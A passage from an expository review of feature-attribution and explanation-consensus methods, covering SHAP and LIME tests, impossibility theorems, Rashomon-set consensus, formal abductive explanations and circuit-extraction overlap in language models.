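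To check whether the explanations had become uninformative, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones. They counted how often an explanation's top five included at least one of these junk features. For random rankings, this would happen more than 98% of the time. Each cell in the table gives the percentage with ordinary training, followed by the percentage with λ = 0.5.

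| Method | Bank marketing | California housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

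On the California data, junk features became more common for five of the six methods, and their rate more than doubled for SHAP. On the other two datasets, they became less common for every method except Integrated Gradients on the bank data, where the rate stayed at zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training does not corrupt explanations. That is fair for two of the datasets, but the California results show that agreement can rise while explanations include more junk.

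The test is also fairly easy to pass. The California data has seven real features, so a junk feature reaches the top five only if it outranks at least three of them. Explanations could rank the real features in entirely the wrong order and still get a perfect score.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't guarantee correct answers to a basic question: how does the output respond when one feature changes slightly? The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and two properties define it. A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

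φ(1) + … + φ(d) = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if it scores each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature. For example, if the model is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), feature 1 must get the score it would get if f₁ were the whole model.

Suppose three models score loan applications using only income, and an applicant earns £50,000. The baseline is an income of zero, where each model's score is 0.

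- **Model A** rises to 1 at £20,000 and then stays flat.
- **Model B** rises steadily, reaches 1 at £50,000 and keeps rising.
- **Model C** rises to 2 at £20,000, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at £50,000.

Each model gives this applicant a score of 1, so a complete method must give income an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in all three. Yet a small pay rise would make no difference under model A, help under model B and hurt under model C. The attribution depends on the output at £50,000 and at the baseline, but the applicant wants to know what happens just above £50,000.

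The theorem covers any rule that uses such scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same". Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting a change when there is one, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting no change, both for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

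A coin toss achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "changes" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So no rule can beat guessing in the worst case. The theorem assumes that features take continuous values, that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, and that the models can be flexible enough to bend as A and C do, which neural networks usually are.

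A worst-case result doesn't show how SHAP performs on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets. No method did well on the three image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel.

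Despite these results, SHAP's scores still have meaning. Completeness is useful for dividing the difference between a prediction and the baseline among the features, but it is a mistake to treat a score as a forecast of how a small change to the input would affect the prediction.

### Does the theorem cover a count?

The theorem still applies to scores averaged over many runs. Averaging preserves linearity, and if the scores in each run add up to the output minus that run's baseline average, the mean scores add up to the output minus the average over all the baselines together.

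Inclusion frequencies do not add up to a difference in outputs, so they need a separate argument. To score income, SHAP runs the model only at the applicant's own income and at incomes from the background data. Suppose two models give the same outputs at the applicant's income of £50,000 and at every background income, but close to £50,000 one model's output is flat while the other's rises with income. With the same random draws, both models give SHAP identical outputs in every run. Income therefore has the same inclusion frequency in both, whatever the list length or the number of runs, so no threshold can reveal which model responds to a small pay rise.

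Using several methods may not help either. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a fixed input and baseline, a model can behave in any chosen way near the input while every complete and linear method gives a feature the same chosen score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore agree on exactly the same score for two models that behave in opposite ways near the input. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME is not complete in this sense, but Slack and colleagues' attack shows that it has other weaknesses.

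The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model directly. To test one feature, the analyst tries n random values within a distance δ of the original and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the test detects a real dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never reports a false one. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features need about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

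### Learned features and their measured effects

Two 2026 studies compare easily observed properties of learned features with what happens when researchers alter those features. Both use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a layer's activity into many features, only some of which are active at a time.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained one on GPT-2 small's activity while it worked out who receives an object. For each of 16 names, it contained a feature that was much more active when that person received the object than when they gave it. Munigety then tested ten of the most selective features on prompts with different places, objects and word orders. Each was active on every prompt where its name was the recipient, so each had an inclusion frequency of 1.

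Ablating the perfectly recurrent features reduced the model's preference for the correct name, normally about 3.7 on its internal scale, by between 0.30 and 1.16, depending on the feature. Every feature therefore had some effect, but the largest effect was about four times the smallest, and perfect recurrence did not reveal this difference.

Selectivity was no better at predicting the effect of ablation. Munigety measured it by dividing each feature's average activity when its name was the recipient by its average activity when the name was the giver. Features with higher ratios tended to have smaller ablation effects (r = −0.56), but with only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A ratio can also be very large just because its denominator is close to zero. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 321 but an effect of only 0.34.

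When the prompts were reworded more heavily, with "gave a book to" becoming "it was John who handed a book to", all ten features still responded strongly to their names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined agreement between attribution methods. They trained two probes, small classifiers that read the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2's learned features. They scored 116 features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

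One probe was linear, so the three methods reduced to the same formula and agreed perfectly. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the measured effects and −0.05 with their direction. The other probe was a small neural network, on which the methods could differ. Their rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and none of the methods predicted the direction.

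The comparison has a weakness, because the scores explain the probe while the effects come from GPT-2 itself. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 makes little use of it when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful". The methods may therefore have described the probes accurately. Altering the same features and measuring the probes' outputs would test this.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a phrase expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with a score of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, SHAP scored between 0.50 and 0.52, whether computed for a single sentence or averaged over many, and so did the probe's own weights. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs.

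## What does agreement across different models or explanation methods show?

Agreement across models is evidence about which features matter in the data they learned from. It can mislead an analyst who wants to know which features one model uses, because that model may rely on a feature that the others ignore.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed that this choice affects even the definition of SHAP. Suppose a model uses only a person's income, and spending is always exactly proportional to income. Interventional SHAP, the version defined earlier, gives spending a score of zero because changing it never changes the output. Observational SHAP estimates missing features from the known ones. Since income can be inferred from spending, each gets half the credit. In their two examples, the interventional version worked better for credit risk and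 the observational version for biological discovery.

### Statements that hold for every good model

The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error on the data is within a chosen tolerance. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping a statement about features only if it is true of every model in the set. This is strict consensus applied to statements such as "age matters more than income".

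To show why, they trained five neural networks on artificial data. The outcome followed a formula that simplifies to

−4cos(2x₁) − 4cos(2x₂) + 1.5x₃

plus a little noise, and a fourth feature, x₄, had no effect. They explained a prediction for which all four features had the same value, so x₁ and x₂ contributed equally. SHAP nevertheless scored x₂ above x₁ in four of the five networks, and averaging the scores also put x₂ first (4.65 against 3.90). A threshold of 0.7 would have accepted that order. But the dissenting network had the second-lowest error of the five, so Laberge and colleagues left x₁ and x₂ unordered. All five networks ranked both above x₃, so that statement stayed. They dropped x₄ because the networks disagreed on whether its score was positive or negative. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked.

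They give two reasons for requiring every model to agree. One is that majority votes can produce an inconsistent ranking. If three models rank three features as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two out of three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The other is that even if 999 models support a statement, a single model that doesn't is still accurate enough to be in the set, so the statement is false for at least one good model. An analyst who considers that model too inaccurate can lower the tolerance to exclude it.

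The tolerance therefore matters as much as the threshold does in other filters, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good rule for setting it. They look for a value at which raising the tolerance slightly would remove few more statements.

A Rashomon set can be infinite, so they calculate the lowest and highest score that any model in it could give a feature. For additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, the range is

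score in the best-fitting model ± c × √(tolerance − error of the best-fitting model)

where c depends on the feature and the data. If the range includes zero, the feature is dropped. In a model of house prices, for example, the lack of a garage lowered the best-fitting model's estimate for the cheapest house, but the range included zero. Laberge and colleagues have similar calculations for kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

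Their study of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people's risk of reoffending for US courts, shows that the rule can leave out a feature the best-fitting model uses. They fitted their own models to published COMPAS scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man who had scored 6 with a 54-year-old white man who had scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the difference. In some models with up to 2% more error, race had the opposite sign, so the rule dropped it. The rule kept age, which had the largest attribution score in every model.

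Laberge and colleagues warn that this result shows nothing certain about COMPAS, which uses 137 factors, while their models used seven. It also describes their best-fitting model poorly. If a court had used that model, the man would have had good reason to ask about race, but race would have been missing from the consensus.

Laberge and colleagues also examined random forests that predict income from census data. They trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. For one woman, gender's score was close to zero in all these forests. Much of this agreement is built in, because any two of the forests share at least 596 trees. A different type of model might also use gender heavily. Laberge and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a company could use such a result in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender.

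### Models that agree because they are alike

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared two models trained on the same census data. Education, sex and age consistently ranked highest in logistic regression, while marital status, relationship and occupation ranked highest in XGBoost, a tree-based model. Among 200 people for whom the models made the same prediction, the two top-three lists contained different features for 99.5%. A filter that required both models to agree would drop sex, so someone auditing the logistic regression would miss it.

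Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression model on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings on cases where all five made the same prediction. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

In a further experiment, retraining XGBoost with a new random seed gave a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation. The new seed probably produced the same model again, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. The 0.68 is therefore a better guide to how closely models of the same type agree. Neural networks agreed even less with one another (0.55), only slightly more than they did with tree-based models (0.51).

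Thackshanaramana also tested whether agreement among four models predicts agreement with a fifth. The reliability score for a case is the average correlation over all pairs of models. The fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana cautions that the thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well on other datasets.

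This is good evidence that high agreement makes an explanation reproducible. It doesn't show that the explanation is true, because every model was explained with SHAP, and an error that SHAP makes on four models can recur on the fifth. The score also depends on the mix of models. Five models form ten pairs, and six of the pairs here consist of two tree-based models. If the tree-based models agreed perfectly with one another and each had a correlation of 0.25 with logistic regression, the score would be (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.25)/10 = 0.7. Averaging within each type of model first would stop the largest group from deciding the result.

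Having more good models does not reliably mean that their explanations differ more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compared pools of 100 networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights usually produced the fewest networks with near-best accuracy, but those networks generally shared the fewest top features.

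Differences between explanations can matter even when models behave the same way. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that behaved identically but had different feature attributions. Their behaviour diverged when conditions changed. A feature that only one policy relies on could therefore help predict when that policy will fail.

### One ranking for many models

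Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when good models disagree. A faithful ranking matches each model's scores, a stable one is the same for every model, and a complete one has no ties. If one good model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income, any ranking without ties must contradict one of them. They argue that such pairs of models are unavoidable when correlated features are interchangeable, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

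The theorem rules out a single ranking that is faithful and complete for all the models, but each model can still have its own ranking that is both. A person who was refused a loan needs only the ranking for the model used in that decision.

For the wider question of what such models tend to learn, Caraker and colleagues average the absolute SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models, and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. The number of models needed to separate two features is about

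2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the gap between the features' average scores and σ is how much the gap varies between models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough, but if σ is ten times Δ, the analyst needs 271. The deployed model stays the same throughout. It may rely almost entirely on income even if the average shows a tie between income and debt.

Deploying the average of the models would remove this mismatch. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, averaging the signed scores of several models gives exactly the scores of the averaged model. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested averaged models in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Two averaged groups of networks had more similar explanations than two single networks. Ley and colleagues measured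 only this similarity, so the explanations could still share errors.

### A vote among image classifiers

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, combined explanations from 81 classifiers of everyday images and from 85 classifiers of bird species. For each photograph they ran LIME on every classifier and gave each region of the image the score

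(1/m) × Σ (region's score in model j)² / (overall size of model j's scores), summing over the m models

Squaring removes the sign, so a region that counts against the predicted species adds as much as one that counts towards it. Another version used SmoothGrad.

The bird dataset includes human-drawn outlines of each bird, and the consensus matched these outlines better than any single classifier's explanation. A vote among 15 classifiers worked almost as well as a vote among all 85. More accurate classifiers' explanations also tended to match the outlines better, with a correlation of 0.93 for LIME.

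This is reasonable evidence that the information that distinguishes the species is mostly on the bird. Li and colleagues describe the consensus as an explanation of the data rather than of the individual models. The consensus doesn't show that any classifier uses the whole bird. If a third of the classifiers relied on the head, a third on the wings and a third on the tail, the average would cover the bird even though each classifier used only one part. Bensmail's averaged gene panel had the same problem, since no single model had produced it.

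As with the knee X-rays, people's judgement of what matters in an image can't establish what a classifier uses. If a classifier relies on the sea in the background to recognise gulls, a faithful explanation will highlight the water and score badly against the bird's outline.

A match is also more likely because each photograph has one main object. In an example with several objects, the consensus only partly matched the human outlines.

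### Combining methods when the relevant features are known

Artificial data lets researchers choose which features matter. In *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023) made four datasets in which three or four features determined the outcome and the rest, up to 72, were noise. They trained five types of model on each dataset, explained the models with six attribution methods, and compared six ways of combining the resulting attributions. A combination succeeded if its top five features included all the relevant ones.

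Plain averaging was nearly perfect. Counting how often each feature appeared near the top, which is the recurrence filter applied across methods, did less well. A noise feature that several methods ranked just behind the relevant ones could be counted often enough to seem important. Averaging each feature's rank succeeded in only 2 of 20 tests.

Banegas-Luna and colleagues' own function did slightly better than plain averaging. It rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then multiplies them by a weight for the model's accuracy,

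(2A − 1)²

where A is the model's score for separating two classes. A model at chance (A = 0.5) gets no weight, and one with A = 0.9 gets 0.64. For classification, the function also gives less weight to individual predictions that the model was unsure about.

The main example from Banegas-Luna and colleagues is a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts an outcome from the most similar rows of data. Plain averaging missed at least one of its four relevant features, while the new function found them all. They credit the accuracy weight, describing the model as almost random with a score of 0.517. But the model predicted a number, not a class, and their results table gives 0.517 as R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, so the model was mediocre rather than random. The weight also makes no sense for R², because it would give no weight to a model that explains half the variation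 and full weight to one that explains none.

The accuracy weight couldn't have changed this result, because the explanations were combined separately for each model, and multiplying all of one model's scores by the same number doesn't change their order. The rescaling is a more likely cause, because it stops a method that produces large numbers from dominating the average.

The test also counts a noise feature in an explanation as an error because the feature is irrelevant in the data, even if the model uses it. A nearest-neighbour model normally measures similarity using every feature, so the noise features do affect its predictions. An explanation that included one of them may have been right about the model.

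### Ten methods and a masking test

Eswar and colleagues combined two attribution methods on language models and measured the damage from removing rows. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, Xu, Anguita and colleagues also combined attribution methods, using ten of them on image classifiers. Each method ranked the 14-by-14-pixel patches of an image. The researchers masked the 20 highest-ranked patches with an uninformative value and tested the classifier again. Lower accuracy after masking means that the classifier needed the highest-ranked patches.

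They combined the rankings by plain averaging and by four voting rules. The Borda count adds up points for each patch's position, and reciprocal rank fusion does the same with extra weight on the top places. The Schulze method compares patches in pairs. Kemeny–Young gives the ranking with the least total disagreement with the rankings being combined. They applied each voting rule to all ten methods and then to a selected subset. The table shows the accuracy after masking.

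| Voting rule | Everyday images, all ten methods | Everyday images, selected methods | Skin images, all ten methods | Skin images, selected methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The best single method left an accuracy of 0.34 on everyday images and 0.52 on skin images (lower is better). Combining all ten methods never beat it on everyday images, and only two of the voting rules beat it on skin images, both narrowly. Plain averaging was worse on both (0.37 and 0.57). When only selected methods were combined, every voting rule beat the best single method.

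The results are less favourable on another measure, which appears to be the share of predictions that stay the same after masking, so lower is again better. On everyday images, the best single method scored 0.34, while the combinations of selected methods scored between 0.37 and 0.43. On skin images, the selected combinations did better than the best single method on this measure too.

Xu and colleagues chose the subset using a noise model, which assumes that each method's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking:

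probability of a ranking ∝ exp(−γ × its distance from the true ranking)

A larger γ means less noise. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they combined the rankings from the top n methods and used the result in its place. They measured how far each method's ranking was from the combined one and tested whether the distances fitted the formula. They then used the smallest n for which the distances fitted.

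This test is circular, because the combined ranking is built from the same methods it is used to evaluate. Suppose each method's score for a patch is the true value, plus an error that all the methods share, plus an error of its own. The average score contains the whole shared error, so subtracting it from each method's score cancels that error. If all ten methods overrate sharp edges by the same amount, the distances will be the same as if none did. Each method also pulls the average towards itself. With three methods that share no error and whose own errors are independent and equally large, the squared distance from the average is typically only two thirds of the squared distance from the true value. The test can therefore show that the methods scatter in the expected way around their consensus, but not that the consensus is close to the truth.

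The masking results don't have this problem, since they come from changing the classifier's input. They are evidence that the selected combinations often found important patches, but they don't show that fitting the noise model was the reason. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the methods to find the top n. If they used masking results, the improvement may have come from leaving out the worst methods. Comparing the selected subset with other subsets of equally good methods that fail the noise test would help settle this.

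They also tested whether independence matters by training models on separate parts of the data before combining their explanations. This made no meaningful difference compared with training every model on the same data, and they conclude that a lack of independence does little harm in practice. But all the models were explained with the same attribution methods, and separate training data can't remove errors that come from those methods.

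## Which genuine features does the filter throw away?

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a salary (a) or a guarantor (b), and also has no unpaid debts (c). The rule is (a OR b) AND c. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, {a, c} and {b, c} are each a minimal set of features that is enough for approval. If an attribution method returns the two sets equally often, c has an inclusion frequency of 1, while a and b have 0.5 each.

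Strict consensus, or any threshold above 0.5, keeps only c, having no debts. That isn't enough for approval, so the consensus set doesn't explain the decision. The filter has dropped a and b, which the model also uses. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, because the other remains, but removing both turns the approval into a refusal.

With k interchangeable features instead of two, each one's frequency falls to 1/k. Ten of them would each have a frequency of 0.1, the same as the random artefact in the earlier 20-run example, so frequency alone can't distinguish these genuine features from the artefact.

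The even split between a and b also depends on the order in which the search tries to delete features. Suppose the search starts with all three features and deletes any it can without losing the approval. If it always tries a first, it deletes a and must then keep b and c, so b has a frequency of 1 and a has 0, even though the model treats a and b identically. Only a random order gives a and b 0.5 each.

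If a rule has more alternatives, the filter can discard every genuine feature. Suppose approval requires (a₁ OR a₂) AND (b₁ OR b₂) AND (c₁ OR c₂). There are eight minimal sets, and each of the six features appears in half of them, so any threshold above 0.5 removes all six.

### Necessary and relevant features

Researchers in formal explanation use logical proof instead of sampling. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The loan decision has two abductive explanations, {a, c} and {b, c}. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation and relevant if it belongs to at least one, so c is necessary and a, b and c are all relevant.

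Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, turned this into a score. The formal feature attribution of a feature is

(number of abductive explanations that contain it) / (total number of abductive explanations)

This score is a feature's inclusion frequency across all minimal explanations, not just a sample. In the paper's example, a tree-based model predicts that a man with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000. The abductive explanations are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}, the same structure as in the loan example. Education scores 1, and working hours and marital status score 0.5 each. The feature "relationship" scores 0, although LIME and SHAP both gave it some importance.

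Each abductive explanation comes with a proof, so none contains an artefact. Every feature that scores above zero is relevant, so a threshold can remove only relevant features. But the proofs cover every combination of feature values, including some that never occur, so a feature may be relevant only because of combinations that no real person could have.

*Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, a 2026 conference paper by Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, proved that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. Strict consensus over all abductive explanations therefore returns the same features as changing them one at a time, so an analyst could find them by querying the model without producing any explanations. Both methods miss any feature that has a substitute.

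Their results for a dataset of cars give an idea of how often this matters. The dataset contains all 1,728 combinations of six features, so they could find every abductive explanation. They report that 76% of the cars had at least one necessary feature, and 24% had features that were relevant but not necessary. Every car must have at least one relevant feature and the two percentages add to 100, so the groups don't overlap. Strict consensus therefore gives the complete explanation for the 76%. For the other 24% it is empty, even though these cars have about 4.6 relevant features on average.

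The "consensus" in the paper's title is a rule of logic, not a vote. Suppose the model approves anyone with a salary and no debts, and anyone with no salary but a guarantor and no debts. An applicant either has a salary or doesn't, so a guarantor and no debts are enough for approval. The rule drops a feature only when the prediction holds for every value of that feature. A single missing case blocks it, whereas a vote with a threshold of 0.7 could pass despite it.

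Explanations built this way remain valid as data are added, but they are long when data are scarce. With 59 animals described by 16 features, the shortest explanation for each animal averaged about 15 features. For the complete car dataset, the average was 2.1 of the six features.

### Should every explanation get one vote?

A feature can be sufficient by itself and still have a low frequency. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a, and also anyone who has b together with at least one of nine documents, d₁ to d₉. An applicant with all eleven features has ten abductive explanations: {a} and the nine pairs from {b, d₁} to {b, d₉}. The frequency of b is 0.9 and that of a is 0.1. A filter at 0.7 therefore drops a, even though a is enough for approval, and keeps only b, which isn't enough without one of the documents.

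Yu and colleagues also define a weighted score that gives each feature less credit for appearing in a longer explanation. It lowers b to 0.45 but leaves a at 0.1. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) shows that the plain and weighted scores correspond to the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which measure the power of voters in a coalition. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls the plain score an "unbiased" measure of influence. That is true only if every minimal explanation should count equally, and in this example nine of the ten explanations are variations on one reason.

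Cooper and Amgoud (2024) point out in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that links between features can also add redundant explanations to the count. Suppose a model refuses anyone marked "under 18" or "under 21". A proof that treats the marks as unrelated gives two explanations for refusing a 16-year-old, who has both. Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by their coverage, the set of cases that each one explains. Everyone under 18 is also under 21, so the "under 18" explanation covers no cases that the "under 21" explanation doesn't, and the analyst can discard it before counting.

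Exact counts are rarely practical. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) proved in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that calculating the score is #P-hard, which strongly suggests that no efficient method exists. The problem is #P-hard even when every contrastive explanation is already known. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. For the loan, these sets are {c} and {a, b}.

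An analyst must usually stop before the list of explanations is complete. The paper's search looks for explanations that differ from those already listed. After finding {a, c}, it might check whether changing a alone can alter the decision. It can't, so b and c must contain another explanation, here {b, c}. This method finds alternatives quickly, but the partial list is not a random sample, so its feature frequencies may differ from those of the full list.

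### Photographs with several sufficient regions

Image classifiers can have substitutes too. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that kept the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original level with the rest blurred or blanked out. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

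The widest search by Shitole and colleagues found two or more completely separate regions in at least 18% of the photographs. If two regions could share one patch, the figure was at least 31%. When a photograph has two separate regions and different runs return different ones, no patch appears in every explanation. They also report an average of 1.87 separate regions per photograph, but their own breakdown, in which 79% of photographs had only one, implies an average of about 1.2.

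A structured attention graph shows several alternative regions of an image, each sufficient for the classification, and how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed from each. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that these graphs raised people's accuracy at predicting the classifier's response to partly covered images from 57% to 86%. Single heatmaps didn't help. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the effect of removing patches, which the heatmaps didn't show.

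### Correlated features split the count

Correlated features can lower one another's selection frequencies when an analyst repeats a selection on different samples of data. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) studies datasets in which a hidden quantity affects the outcome but the analyst has only noisy copies of it, such as several test scores that all reflect ability. In each sample, the lasso selects whichever copy happens to fit best. The other copies then explain little more of the outcome, so the lasso selects different features instead.

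They proved this for two equally good copies and a third feature with a weaker effect. With enough data, the lasso almost always picks one of the copies first, each about half the time, and then the weaker feature. Stability selection can therefore drop both copies and keep the weaker feature, even though every run included a copy.

The same thing happened in a simulation with 200 rows and 100 features. Ten features were copies of the hidden quantity, ten had weaker effects of their own and 80 were noise. Each copy would have predicted the outcome better than any of the other 90 features, but many of the weaker features had higher inclusion frequencies than the copies. This made predictions from stability selection noticeably worse for most model sizes.

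Faletto and Bien's remedy is to count clusters of features. For a cluster C, the frequency is

s(C) = (1/B) Σ 1[S_b contains at least one member of C], summing over b from 1 to B

In the loan example, the cluster {a, b} has a frequency of 1. The limits on false selections proved by Meinshausen and Bühlmann and by Shah and Samworth also hold for clusters. The analyst has to know the clusters beforehand or estimate them from the data.

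However, large clusters have an advantage. If ten artefacts each have an independent 0.1 chance of appearing in a run, at least one appears in 65% of runs. With 20 artefacts the figure is 88%, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. Comparing each cluster with random groups of the same size would be fairer.

Clustering by correlation also suits variable selection better than explaining a finished model, because whether one feature can substitute for another depends on the model and correlation is measured from the data alone. Having a salary and having a guarantor may be uncorrelated among applicants, so clustering could miss that either one satisfies the loan rule. It would also group spending with income in the earlier example, although that model used only income.

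### Interchangeable circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges can do the same job. In their copying task, a language model receives a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. For each size, they used five sets of prompts and ran three extractions per set. Four sets each used words from a different frequency range in the training data, and the fifth mixed the ranges.

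Like the deletion search in the loan example, the extraction method goes through the network's edges and removes each one that can be dropped with barely any change to the output. Once it has removed one of two interchangeable edges, it has to keep the other, and a slight difference between prompts can determine which one it removes.

| Model size (parameters) | Overlap between circuits from different sets | Accuracy on own set | Accuracy on other sets | Share of circuit accuracy kept by strict consensus |
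|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14% |

In the largest model, circuits from different sets had an overlap of only 0.37, but on average they worked almost as well on one another's prompts as on their own. Even with words from the same frequency range, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions, and accuracy hardly changed when the researchers tested one extraction's circuit on another's prompts. Transfer in this model was uneven, however, with circuits from rarer words scoring 92% on common words and circuits from common words scoring 72% on rarer ones.

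Interchangeable edges may explain why strict consensus did so badly while the edges shared by most sets kept almost all the accuracy. Suppose a circuit needs one of two interchangeable edges, and each extraction keeps one at random. The chance that all five extractions keep the same edge is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. But one of the two must appear in at least three of the five, so a majority vote always keeps exactly one. With three interchangeable edges, a majority vote keeps none of them 37% of the time.

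The majority rule also worked on a second task, subject–verb agreement. Keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five sets gave accuracy within 4% of the full circuits' on average in every model, and strict consensus again did much worse.

Another of their results is harder to interpret. They report that when they added the edges found in only one set to the strict consensus, accuracy on the other sets rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the edges' own set. But in all five models, the rise on the edges' own set equals the entire gap between the strict consensus and the full circuit, so the test may have restored every missing edge, including those shared by several sets. If it did, the result shows again that whole circuits transfer, but does not show what the rarest edges contribute.

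Removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to 0.44% or less. The rest of the model couldn't do the task, so the circuits were not complete alternatives to one another. Likewise, removing {a, c} in the loan rule causes a refusal because c has no substitute, even though a does.

Low overlap can also mean that the model uses different mechanisms, which may be why different prompt templates gave different circuits in GPT-2 small. To check that their tests could detect this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pair after another. Ablation confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two tasks. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one cue did not help with the other.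 Swapping circuits between conditions can therefore help distinguish edges that substitute for each other from edges that do different jobs.

### Genes that only some models rank highly

A filter across many models can also discard features that matter to only some of them. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using gene activity. There was one model for each combination of 100 training-test splits and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that shrinks a model's coefficients.

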